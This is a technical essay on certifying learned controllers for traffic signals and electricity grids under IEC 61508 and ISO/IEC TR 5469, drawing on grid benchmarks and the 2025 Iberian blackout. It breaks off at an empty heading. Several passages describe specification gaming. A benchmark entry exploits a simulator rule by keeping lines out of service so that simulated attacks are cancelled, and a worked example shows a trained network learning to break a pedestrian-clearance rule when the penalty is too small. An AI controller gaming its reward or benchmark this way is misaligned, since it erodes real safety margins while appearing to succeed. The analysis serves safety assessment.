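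A 2016 EU regulation sets technical requirements for newly connected generators, and Regulation 2017/1485 sets rules for grid operators. NERC has separate groups of standards for balancing (BAL) and voltage (VAR). These rules specify how the grid or plant must perform, for example the voltage range a generator must withstand, and largely leave the method to the owner. A learned controller could therefore comply without anyone examining how it was trained.

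In 2020, Ruisheng Diao and colleagues described a prototype of a learned voltage controller in a control centre at the Jiangsu provincial grid company in China. The prototype exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. They had trained it by reinforcement learning to keep voltages in range and reduce losses without overloading lines, and they evaluated it on snapshots of the actual network. Such snapshots provide better evidence than a test grid, but they cannot show how the next hour would have gone if operators had followed the controller's choice. The method also included periodic online retraining, so a certifier would need to know which version produced each result.

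### Dispatch advice and the simulated competitions

Much of the research on learned grid operation uses benchmarks from L2RPN (Learning to Run a Power Network), a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started. Entrants write a controller for a simulated grid, and trained policies have won some rounds. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic, held a similar challenge in 2026.

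*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the competition's five top-ranked entries. The simulated grid has 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators. The controller receives the flows, a forecast and a list of planned outages every five minutes of simulated time. It can switch lines, rearrange connections inside a substation, or change generation and storage. A line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if its load exceeds twice its limit. A simulated attacker also disconnects lines.

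The entry contains no learned decision rule. It proposes actions from a stored library and by conventional optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios and made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds. The team also tried learned components that proposed actions, ranked them, or chose them outright. None gave a detectable benefit, and the policy that chose actions outright performed worse after training than before. The team limits this finding to the models it tested, but a utility considering a learned controller should first find out how well a conventional one performs, since it would be easier to certify.

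The 19 failures are about 9 per cent of the scenarios, but as with the crossroads network, this simulation result is not a PFD. The benchmark schedules an attack in each of three regions about every 32 hours, far more often than real grids lose lines to attackers. Each scenario also covers a week of operation, whereas a PFD is the probability of failure per demand on a safety function.

One part of the entry exploits a rule of the benchmark. The simulator cancels an attack if any of the lines open to attack in that region is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 local runs, Krame Kadurha and colleagues counted 62 attacks with this policy and 2,378 without it. They acknowledge that an attacker able to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy. On a real grid, the policy would reduce the N-1 margin without any benefit.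 People designed and documented this policy, but reinforcement learning in the same simulator could also produce it, and it would then be recorded only in the controller's weights.

Tools for real control rooms give their operators more say. GridOptions, developed at the Dutch-German transmission operator TenneT, suggests ways to relieve congested lines. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), it offers only one mode, in which the AI assists and people keep full control. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, likewise presents machine learning as a way to give operators real-time recommendations. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding more tools of this kind under its Genesis Mission.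 *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes language-model agents that work further from direct control of the grid, setting up and running simulation studies for transmission operators under human oversight.

An operator can overrule a tool's advice only with enough time and an independent way to check it. With ten minutes and three switching options, an operator can run each option through an ordinary power-flow program, which calculates line loadings from the laws of physics. Thirty seconds is too short for that check, so the operator can only trust the tool or ignore it. IEC accepts that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but the draft third edition of IEC 61508 does not cover the human factors of such a design in detail, so the certifier has to find evidence on them elsewhere.

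Records are another weak point. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who thinks most utilities couldn't retrace what inputs an AI system used, what it did and why. Without a log of these, nobody can tell after an incident whether the operator followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

### Where IEC 61508 applies in energy

In the energy sector, IEC 61508 is used mainly for equipment that can injure people nearby. Safety functions in a power station include cutting the fuel when a boiler flame goes out and stopping a turbine before overspeed breaks it apart. Nuclear plants have their own standard, IEC 61513, which adapts IEC 61508. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) uses nuclear plants as its example of SIL 4 and notes that systems at that level are rare. Manufacturers sell SIL-rated arc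 detectors for substations because an electric arc in a switchgear cabinet can kill a technician standing in front of it.

Grid batteries resemble the junction most closely. A learned controller may decide when to charge and sell, while a battery management system disconnects the cells if they get too hot or their voltage leaves the permitted range. IEC 62619, the safety standard for industrial lithium batteries, cites IEC 61508 as one basis for the functional safety of such protection. The learned controller can stay outside the safety function if it cannot change the limits or delay the disconnection. The analysis should still include fire detection and suppression, because disconnecting a burning cell does not put it out.

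IEC marks the software part of the standard as "of high relevance for Smart Grid" in its catalogue, but this label creates no obligation. The standard's scope also limits its use for grids. According to the draft third edition, the standard is mainly concerned with failures that could affect the safety of people or the environment, but "could be used" to specify systems that protect equipment or product where the consequences are economic.

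A transformer is equipment, so the optional extension covers its protection. The extension is less suited to blackouts, because most of the loss falls on customers whose fridges, trains and factories stop, while the grid's own equipment may be undamaged. People also die in blackouts. News reports from the Iberian blackout of April 2025 described three members of one family in Galicia who died of carbon monoxide poisoning after running a generator. Such deaths are foreseeable, which is a good argument for counting them. But they depend on households, hospitals and weather that relay engineers don't control, and there is no agreed way to use them to set a SIL for one relay among thousands. A certifier can give a SIL for the local hazards but has to take the requirements for the blackout from the grid rules.

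Europe's grid operators rate incidents on a severity scale that runs up to 3 for a blackout and is based on lost load, lost generation and time outside limits. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reprints a section of the official report on the Iberian blackout, shows why these thresholds would make a poor training reward. Voltage in Spain exceeded 110 per cent of nominal for 16 seconds before the collapse, but the scale records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not count. The lost generation and load did count, but a voltage controller in Spain that was penalised only for recorded voltage violations would have received no penalty during those 16 seconds.

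### The Iberian blackout and the missing safe state

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The final report of a 49-member expert panel, published in March 2026 and summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes the event to several interacting factors, including oscillations, weak control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that disconnected. Although no learned controller caused the blackout, it is relevant here because conventional devices, each protecting its own equipment, together cut off the supply.

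Half an hour earlier, power had begun to oscillate across the grid. Operators damped the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports, but this left the lines lightly loaded. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, so the voltage rose. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, traces one of the oscillations to a probable control fault inside a solar plant. Red Eléctrica is an interested party, and it left the plant's owner to explain the fault.

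At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, a transformer in Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 Mvar (megavolt-amperes reactive) of reactive power. The voltage at the nearby transmission substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. Another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). NESO, the British system operator, points out that each disconnection raised the already high voltage further, because the disconnected generator could no longer help regulate it. The higher voltage then tripped the next generator.

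Disconnecting on high voltage protects the plant owner's inverters and transformers, but whether these plants should have tripped when they did is contested. Red Eléctrica calls several of the trips inappropriate because the voltage where the plants joined the transmission network was within limits. The expert panel found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, but it also criticised the narrow margin that Spain allowed. According to POWER Magazine, the 400 kV grid could run at up to 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

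Losing so much generation lowered the frequency and triggered automatic load shedding. At 49.5 Hz it disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants, then more pumps, industrial customers and local networks. Removing load raises voltage, so the shedding made the original overvoltage worse. Red Eléctrica (2025) states that load shedding in the transmission grid activated correctly, which a PFD calculation would count as a success. Certifying the shedding relays to SIL 4 would not have changed the outcome, because they were specified to respond to low frequency and the grid was failing from high voltage. The panel recommends updating the defence plans to account for fast voltage changes.

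The lines to France and Morocco then opened, which kept both neighbours' grids running but cut Spain and Portugal off from outside help. Spain collapsed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada trip. Operators still had shunt reactors in reserve, with about 58 per cent of the capacity connected at 12:32, but they had to switch them by hand. Advice from a learned tool could not have helped in those 27 seconds, though it might have in the half hour before.

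For a learned grid controller, none of the obvious fallbacks is safe in every case:

- **Disconnecting** protects the device, and the Iberian sequence shows what happens when many devices do it together.
- **Holding the last setting** can be wrong as soon as conditions change. Spain's direct-current link to France was set to constant power, so it went on exporting 1,000 MW while Spain was running out of generation.
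- **A fixed rule** is more predictable but not neutral. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 Mvar at 100 MW absorbs only 10 at 50 MW, whatever the voltage needs.
- **Doing nothing** completed 152 of the 764 local runs in the AI4REALNET benchmark, against 706 for the full controller. The benchmark is much harsher than daily operation, but a controller is most likely to fail in just such unusual conditions.

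The safety requirements specification must therefore specify a fallback for each operating condition and who verifies it on the network as a whole. Operators who use dispatch advice can return to their ordinary tools if they have stayed in practice with them, but a fast voltage controller needs another working controller as its fallback.

Safety functions are harder to identify when the hazard comes from many small devices together. In the last minute before the Granada trip, Red Eléctrica saw about 430 MW of unexplained extra demand, most of which it attributes to lost output from rooftop panels and other installations below 1 MW. A hazard analysis for one rooftop inverter would find almost no risk to the grid. But if a manufacturer sends the same learned control policy to 200,000 inverters of 5 kW each, a systematic fault in that policy could disconnect all 1,000 MW at once.

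### Gas and water

Operators of gas and water networks have more time to respond than operators of electricity grids, because pipes and reservoirs store what customers use. A pump can often stop for an hour without anyone losing supply, whereas an electricity grid must balance supply and demand from second to second. Many safety functions in gas and water networks also protect people directly, so IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511, fit these networks better than they fit electricity grids.

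Gas pressure is the clearest case. Regulators reduce the pressure before gas reaches homes, and a second device limits it if the first one fails. In September 2018, workers in Massachusetts' Merrimack Valley took an old main out of service while the regulators' pressure-sensing lines were still attached to it. As pressure in the abandoned pipe fell, the regulators opened further and sent high-pressure gas into homes, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. The backup regulators didn't limit the pressure because they were sensing it in the same abandoned pipe. A learned pressure controller with that input could not have detected the overpressure either, nor could a safety monitor that shared the input.

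Shutting a gas valve removes the overpressure, but it can put out pilot lights, so crews have to check homes before restoring the gas. Closing off a water supply keeps a bad batch from reaching taps, but if pressure in the mains falls too far, hydrants run dry and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks. Operators can usually avoid that by shutting the treatment works' outlet and supplying the town from a clean reservoir, but this safe state lasts only some hours.

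## Deciding whether the standard admits a learned component

A hazard analysis may leave a learned controller inside a safety function, for example if a trained policy decides which districts lose power in an emergency. The certifier must then determine whether IEC 61508 allows such software there. The 2010 edition barely mentions artificial intelligence, and engineers interpret the little it contains in two ways. ISO and IEC have since published a scheme for classifying AI components, and the drafts of the third edition rely on it.

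### What Table A.2 rules out

Tables in Part 3 grade software techniques at each SIL. Table A.2, on software architecture, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration", in which a system rearranges its own software on the remaining hardware after a fault. IEC makes no recommendation about either at SIL 1 and marks both "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4.

On the broad reading, this bars AI of any kind above SIL 1. If IEC distrusts AI even in a supporting task such as correcting faults, it would probably not accept AI in the main function. A learned controller could then never be part of the SIL 3 equipment that Luxembourg and Lauf require at their junctions.

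Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the row more narrowly. Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certifier TÜV Rheinland. They argue that IEC meant AI that reacts to a fault in the control system, which would make the system unpredictable. A network that chooses signal stages during normal operation isn't reacting to a fault, so on this reading the row doesn't cover it.

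The wording of the standard mostly supports the narrow reading. Neighbouring rows in Table A.2 also concern what software does after a fault, such as retrying an operation or carrying on with reduced functions. Part 7 describes an AI technique whose rules might be "derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". That fits the expert systems of the 1990s, whose rules people could read, much better than it fits 580 trained weights. But the description also mentions "supervisory actions", which could go beyond repairing faults, so the broad reading has some basis.

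Some learned components fall under the row on either reading. For example, when a detector at the crossroads fails, a second network could estimate the missing vehicle count from the other seven lanes. This is fault correction by AI, which IEC 61508 does not recommend at SIL 2 or above.

"Not recommended" is weaker than "forbidden". Under Annex A of Part 3, a developer who wants to use such a technique should set out the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The reasons should refer to the properties listed in Annex C, which for a software architecture include predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test. A vendor who first contacts the assessor with a finished network has therefore missed a step. An assessor can't refuse a learned component solely because the row doesn't recommend it. A developer who persuades the assessor that the row doesn't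 apply still has to meet the rest of Part 3.

Braband and Schäbe propose to meet the demand for predictability by accepting behaviour that is statistically predictable and counting the AI's errors against the safety function's budget for random failures. If the crossroads network were part of a SIL 3 function and could use half the budget, it would be allowed 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. It makes 720 decisions an hour, so at most one decision in about 14 billion could be dangerous, which would be hard to meet. The proposal also departs from IEC 61508, which does not assign failure rates to software faults. In addition, a rate measured at one junction may be wrong for another.

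The written rules for railways have been stricter. EN 50128, the European standard for railway signalling software, marked AI fault correction as not recommended from SIL 1 upwards. CENELEC replaced it in 2023 with EN 50716, which had a draft amendment in 2026. Road signal engineers may encounter these standards because EN 50556 refers them to the railway standard EN 50129, which relies on the software standard. The assessor should check which edition the contract names and whether it adopts the draft amendment, which isn't binding otherwise.

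### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies an AI component by how well existing methods can deal with it and what it can do to a safety function, rather than only by whether AI is allowed. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), reproduces the text unchanged. A technical report contains guidance and no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC present the classification scheme only as an example.

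The technology class answers the question about methods:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the component using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards don't work, and no known methods fill the gap.

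One product can contain components of different classes. At the crossroads, the code that multiplies and adds is ordinary software and belongs to class I, while the 580 weights are class II or III. Under TR 5469, engineers may be able to treat even a trained model as class I if they can analyse and verify its parameters, or extract what it has learned and use that as validated engineering knowledge. If they found that the network does well mainly because it extends the main-road green by eight seconds at rush hour, they could write that rule into a conventional plan and discard the network.

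The border between classes II and III depends on what methods are available for the particular task, so a claim of class II needs its own argument. The argument for the crossroads network is fairly good. Suppose each lane count runs from 0 to 20 and the time since the stage began takes 24 values. With four possible current stages, the network can receive about 3.6 trillion inputs. A computer that checks a million a second could check them all in six weeks. The developers could therefore establish what the network selects in every situation within those ranges, though this doesn't yet show what happens over a whole evening of traffic.

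For class II, ISO and IEC suggest dividing the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from them (which includes training), and producing outputs. For each stage, the developers specify the properties they need, choose methods to achieve them and set acceptance criteria. At the crossroads, they might want the data to cover detector failures, with a minimum number of simulated hours for each failed detector as the criterion. Together, the criteria must support an argument that the risk is acceptable. For the conventional part of the work, an annex goes through the techniques in Part 3 of IEC 61508.

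The usage level describes the component's role. The examples in the last column apply the definitions in TR 5469 to traffic and grids:

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A network that decides which load to shed |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but can't make its decisions | A network that looks for signs of wear in a protective relay |
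| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that drafts code for a signal safeguarding unit |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A language model that drafts code for an operator's alarm display |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller whose bad choices make a safety monitor trip more often |
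| D | Is not part of the safety function, and segregation and behaviour control keep it from having any effect | A maintenance forecast that runs on copied data |

Combining the two scales gives the report's Table 1, which is simpler than its six levels and three classes suggest:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | When the component may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing risk reduction concepts | The same concepts plus an appropriate set of further requirements | No suitable methods known in 2024 | Only offline, during development |
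| D | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts | Also in service |

The five levels from A1 to C get identical entries. The requirements are supposed to differ by level, but ISO and IEC leave developers to work them out from the later chapters and examples. The scheme therefore doesn't specify how much more evidence an A1 component needs than a C component. It does, however, allow a class III component only at level D.

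A footnote to the table in TR 5469 limits systems to offline learning, but the report's text is less strict. The text only advises considering systems that change their own behaviour "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C. A developer could cite that advice in favour of learning in service, but the footnote is more specific, and an assessor would have good reason to follow it.

### Classifying three components

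The first example is a network inside an emergency load-shedding function, like the policy that Huang and colleagues trained on a simulated grid. If the owner has specified load shedding as a safety function, the network is at level A1, because it decides automatically which blocks of load to disconnect. It may learn only offline. Its class is harder to establish because the inputs are continuous voltages that change over time, so nobody can list them all, and the disturbances that matter are rare outside the simulator. Until the developers can specify methods and acceptance criteria that cover such disturbances, the policy is class III and the scheme does not admit it.

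The network would have a better chance of being admitted if its task were smaller. A conventional relay could decide when to shed load and how much, leaving the network to choose which of three 200 MW blocks to disconnect. Because every choice would shed the same amount of load, the developers would mainly have to show that none of the three overloads a line or cuts off a hospital. The network would still be at level A1, but Class II is plausible for this smaller task.

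A component can have different usage levels for different hazards, and the certifier has to record each of them. Suppose the network only acted earlier than the conventional relays, which would still operate at 49.0 Hz. Level C includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical. The network would qualify for the hazard of shedding too little load, because the relays would still shed load if it failed to. It would not qualify for the hazard of shedding load unnecessarily, because the relays can't reconnect a district that the network has cut off.

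The same is true of a learned signal plan behind an interlock. At the crossroads, the interlock is the safeguarding unit between the network and the lamps. For conflicting greens, level D is realistic because the network can't influence the safeguarding unit or the stored clearance times. For the long wait on the side road, the network is at level C. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, and a network that keeps the side road waiting does this by making the cycle monitor trip more often.

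Risk depends directly on the demand rate. If the cycle monitor fails on one demand in 100 and faces one demand a year, a driver is left waiting without protection about once a century. If the network causes ten demands a year, this happens about once a decade with the same monitor. At that rate, the monitor also operates in high-demand mode instead of low-demand mode, so its PFD is no longer the right measure.

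Developers need to settle the network's class at level C, where a class III network is not acceptable, but not at level D, where it is. If the monitor would trip at 120 seconds, one way to reach D is to add conventional code that serves the side road after 110. The network then can't cause the trip unless that code fails, and the developers have to assess the code instead. This approach doesn't work at a junction next to a level crossing where nothing else detects the queue. The network's own choices would keep cars off the track there, which puts it at level A1.

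A forecasting tool can affect safety even if it only advises operators. Braband and Schäbe expect assistance systems to need no SIL if a person can always override them, but an operator who has no second forecast will rarely override the first. If the tool underestimates tomorrow's peak demand by 600 MW and the operators schedule too little reserve, automatic load shedding becomes more likely. This raises the demand rate on the load-shedding function, so the tool is at level C. It can move to level D if a conventional rule sets the reserve high enough to cover the tool's largest credible error, or if operators use the forecast only for tasks such as planning staff shifts.

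Developers have a strong incentive to claim level D, because it lets them use any class of AI and update the model in service. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) concerns AI that helps operators see where leaking hydrogen is spreading. It notes that AI systems at level D can be used with existing risk reduction measures, and that online updating can help in complex environments. Level D is defensible where gas detectors start the ventilation by themselves. If operators rely on the predicted gas cloud to choose an escape route, a wrong prediction can affect people's safety, and a certifier should ask for evidence before accepting D. TR 5469 places tools that help a human supervisor foresee the outcome of a decision at "Usage Level C or D", and warns that adding a person can introduce new risks.

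### Whether the scheme fits feedback controllers

In the most direct criticism of TR 5469, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that the technical report's description of AI doesn't fit controllers, the kind of software its classification is supposed to sort. He quotes a passage that describes AI as a model containing knowledge and an algorithm that uses this knowledge to produce an output such as a prediction. In this description, the model works like an oracle that conventional software queries.

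Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s. Sensors feed a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, a neural network helps turn that information into commands, the aircraft moves, and the sensors report the new state. The network never queries the model and receives no other inputs. Ladkin could accept both differences as special cases of the report's architecture. But the controller outputs commands instead of a prediction, a difference he calls irreconcilable. The learned part is also the controller itself, which can cause harm directly, whereas the quoted text compares the algorithm to a software library. He concludes that the report will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

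Part of this objection does not apply to the published text, because clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469 describes a model and its parameters, not an algorithm and a model. The parameters hold what the system learned in training, and the model uses them to compute an output. The crossroads network fits this description, since its layout is the model and its 580 weights are the parameters. It would also fit the wording that Ladkin quotes, because each of its four scores is a prediction of future reward and a line of ordinary code selects the highest. Ladkin also acknowledges that the passage gives prediction as only one example of an output and that he did not examine others.

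His conclusion is stronger than his argument from the diagrams. A controller's output changes its next input, and the diagram of the three stages in TR 5469 leaves out such feedback loops, as a note there acknowledges. At the crossroads, holding the side road at red makes its queue grow, perhaps to a length that never occurred in training, where the network's choices may be even worse. Checking all 3.6 trillion inputs would establish what the network does next in each situation, but whether it meets the two-minute limit on waiting depends on 24 consecutive decisions and on the cars that arrive between them. Meeting acceptance criteria for single outputs is therefore not enough to support a safety claim for a controller.

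A certifier can use the report's passages on some hazards of learning by trial and error, such as a system that finds an unintended way to earn its reward, or one that explores dangerous actions while still connected to the plant. The developers have to add their own requirement for the behaviour of the closed loop. Ladkin suggests a demanding one, that an adaptive controller should be accurate on every input within its operating range. Even this requirement needs a definition of accuracy that covers the outcome of a sequence of commands.

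### What the third edition would change

IEC's project records for Parts 1 and 3 show that voting on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. As of early December 2026, IEC does not appear to have published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until IEC publishes the third edition, the 2010 edition applies, including Table A.2.

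The 2025 draft of Part 1 contains the clearest statement on AI, though IEC circulated it with a warning that it was subject to change and not for use as a reference. Under this draft, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI. The draft's scope does not include a similar provision for class III software. According to a note, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL-rated processor for a class III network, and a careless buyer might think the rating covers the network.

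The corresponding sentence in the 2025 draft of Part 3 is garbled. IEC wrote that the standard "does apply" to class I, then listed classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb. Readers could take this to include all three classes, or to be what remains of a sentence that excluded the last two. TS 22440 is only a source of further details in the Part 3 draft, whereas it is a condition for class II in the Part 1 draft. The two drafts also give different clause numbers in Part 4 for the definitions of the classes. The Part 1 draft is the better guide to the committee's intent because its sentence is complete and agrees with TR 5469, but neither draft can support a certificate.

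The list of changes that accompanied the final vote suggests that the new edition will classify AI components and leave most of the requirements to other documents. For Part 1, IEC lists a clarification of the scope on AI and references to external guidance. IEC doesn't mention AI in the changes to Part 3, but some of them would affect a learned controller. New rules for offline software tools would affect the training program, separate guidance on data-driven systems may affect the weights, and IEC has also revised the proven-in-use rules. Readers of the published edition should also check whether Table A.2 still has the AI row, because a "not recommended" there would be hard to reconcile with a scope that admits class II.

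### If the standard appears before TS 22440

TS 22440 is supposed to turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, published the original proposal, which argues that existing general standards for functional safety don't comprehensively cover AI and that this makes it hard for industries to adopt. The project began as a single document. On 6 May 2024 it became three parts, and their status differs:

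| Part | Content | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered as a new project in May 2024, with no later stage recorded by January 2025 |
| 2 | Guidance | The same |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft, with the comment period closed in April 2026 |

The dates for Parts 1 and 2 come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* and its companion record for Part 2, and the date for Part 3 comes from the ISO/IEC record of that draft. Parts 1 and 2 have probably advanced since January 2025, as *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* described TS 22440 in October 2026 as a committee draft still under development. A committee draft normally needs at least one more round of voting before publication, so the third edition of IEC 61508 may well be published before TS 22440.

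If it does, and if it keeps the wording of the 2025 draft, class I components will be unaffected. The standard will apply to class II components only together with requirements that don't officially exist yet, so a developer will have no complete set to comply with. TR 5469 can't supply the missing requirements, because it contains only guidance. A committee draft of TS 22440 could show the developer what to expect, but the final text may differ, and an assessor who certified against the draft would have to reopen the work.

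The legal weight of the condition is also unclear. A clause in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1 lists the documents a user must apply with the standard, and TS 22440 isn't among them, so a supplier might argue that the specification is optional. The scope sentence is stronger evidence that the specification is mandatory, because it calls the contents of TS 22440 "additional requirements", but the published edition ought to resolve the contradiction.

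A utility that wants to install a learned controller during this gap has three realistic options. It can keep the controller at level D, where the class doesn't matter. It can reduce the learned part until engineers can verify it as class I. Or, if its contract or sector standard still refers to the 2010 edition, it can use class II methods under that edition, in which case it should get the assessor's written agreement to the justification before paying to train the controller. This last option is the riskiest, because another assessor could take the broad reading of Table A.2 and reject the argument.

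## Arguing systematic capability from specification, development and verification

A supplier who takes route 1S claims that disciplined development has kept systematic faults out of the software. The assessor tests this claim phase by phase, using the tables of techniques in Part 3 of IEC 61508. Annex A of TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, goes through the same tables row by row and comments on each technique. According to most of the comments, the technique also applies to AI, but notes in the annex restrict it to class I components. The supplier still has to show that the 580 weights at the crossroads are class I, so the comments are not evidence for them.

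This table follows the main phases for a network inside a safety function:

| Phase in Part 3 | Evidence for conventional software | Evidence for trained weights | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements specification | Numbered requirements, each testable | The same requirements for the function as a whole | A statement of what the network should do in each situation |
| Architecture | Modules, each with its own requirements | The network's layout and the checks around it | A way to assign a requirement to part of the network |
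| Design and coding | Coding standard, code review | A record of the data, reward and settings used in training | Anything a reviewer could read for errors |
| Module testing | Tests of each function, with a measure of coverage | Tests of chosen inputs | A measure of coverage that means something |
| Verification | Review, static analysis, sometimes proof | Proofs of single properties | Proof of the behaviour over time |
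| Validation | Tests of the finished system against each requirement | The same tests, plus simulation | A reason to expect the same in untested situations |

The guide by The 61508 Association allows alternatives to the techniques in the tables if they meet the spirit of the standard and the assessor finds them appropriate for the requirement and the SIL. The guide's scale of rigour comes from Part 3, and its top grade, R3, is for systematic reasoning such as a formal proof.

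### The code, the timing and the hardware

The code that applies the weights is ordinary software, and at the crossroads it does 544 multiplications per decision. A developer can write it in under a hundred lines, follow a coding standard and have a colleague review it. Larger networks usually run on general-purpose libraries. According to TR 5469, the coding rules apply to these libraries too, but formal analysis works only for portions of them because they are so large, so the developer of a small network has good reason to avoid them.

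The controller's timing is easier to establish than that of many conventional programs. It always performs the same number of operations, so a processor that performs a million multiplications a second needs about half a millisecond to run it, whatever the traffic. The hardware needs the usual failure-rate data and self-tests. A checksum over the stored weights can detect a flipped bit in memory, but it only confirms that the weights are the ones the supplier shipped.

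Some techniques give good-looking results that provide little evidence about the weights themselves. Testers of conventional software measure the share of a program's statements and branches that their tests have executed. In a conventional signal plan, the two-minute rule has its own branch, so the coverage report shows whether any test has exercised it. The crossroads program has a branch that sets negative sums to zero and runs 32 times for each decision, so a handful of tests will usually cover every statement and both outcomes of the branch. The supplier can then truthfully report 100 per cent coverage after trying only those few of the 3.6 trillion possible inputs.

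Limits on module size also need a new unit. TR 5469 suggests counting nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. This is sensible because engineers can analyse a network of 580 weights far more thoroughly than one of 580 million, though they cannot read either the way they read code.

The crossroads network is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing in memory from one run to the next. Its output depends only on the current thirteen numbers, so the developers can examine each decision separately, and an assessor can count this in the network's favour. One row of the annex lists stateless design as inappropriate for AI, which is too pessimistic for this network.

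### From requirement to reward

For example, the controller must never shorten the pedestrian clearance time. For the 12-metre crossing, this becomes a numbered requirement that no conflicting traffic gets a green for 10 seconds after a pedestrian green ends. In a conventional controller, the architecture assigns the requirement to the module that changes stages, and one line in that module compares a timer with the stored 10 seconds. A tester requests the change after 9.9 seconds, when the module must refuse it, and again after 10 seconds. An engineer repeats the test on site with a stopwatch. The assessor can trace the requirement forward to the line and its tests, and can trace each line back to a requirement to find code that no requirement calls for.

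Developers of learned signal controllers tend to keep this kind of rule outside the neural network. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes a controller that learns only how long each green should last, between 15 and 60 seconds, while the yellow intervals stay fixed at 3 seconds. *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) puts the constraints on a learned signal controller into a Petri net, a diagram of states and permitted transitions. Part 3 lists one kind of Petri net as a modelling technique, so engineers can review and trace such a diagram by their usual methods.

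Suppose a developer removes the timer anyway and gives the crossroads network a fifth option, all red, which has to last 10 seconds after each pedestrian green. The network grows to 645 weights. During training, the simulator subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever vehicles get a green after only 5 seconds of all red. If the penalty is 25, the network can learn to break the rule in heavy traffic, because starting the green 5 seconds early might leave three fewer vehicles waiting at every later decision, which is worth up to 3 × 10 = 30 in reward.

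A larger penalty removes this incentive. With at most 20 vehicles in each of eight lanes, the total penalty for waiting can't exceed

8 × 20 × 10 = 1,600

so a penalty of 2,000 for an early green outweighs any possible saving.

Even this reward isn't a safety specification. It makes the early green a bad choice for a network that estimates every total correctly, but training produces only approximations. If the training program never tried an early green with all eight lanes full, the network's score for that choice is an extrapolation from other situations. TR 5469 describes the same difficulty in general terms. The selection of training data and the measure of success replace the specification, and they contain no individual statements that anyone could trace. No line of the program or identifiable group of the 645 weights implements the 10-second rule.

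Running the simulator until it has produced 100,000 pedestrian greens without an early vehicle green would give useful evidence, but only about the traffic that the simulator generated. The developer can check this rule completely, because the network makes only one decision that could break it, 5 seconds into the all-red period. At that moment, the stage and the time are known and only the eight lane counts vary, which leaves 21⁸, or about 38 billion, inputs. At a million inputs a second, a computer needs ten and a half hours to check whether all red has the highest score in every case.

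If the developer derives a property of the network from the requirement and a check shows that this file of weights has it, that replaces the forward trace and gives R3 evidence for this one requirement. The backward trace is still missing, because the assessor cannot tell whether the weights also do something that nobody asked for. In this case, defining and checking the property replaces a single line of code, and every further requirement needs its own property and check.

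### Training data and training tools

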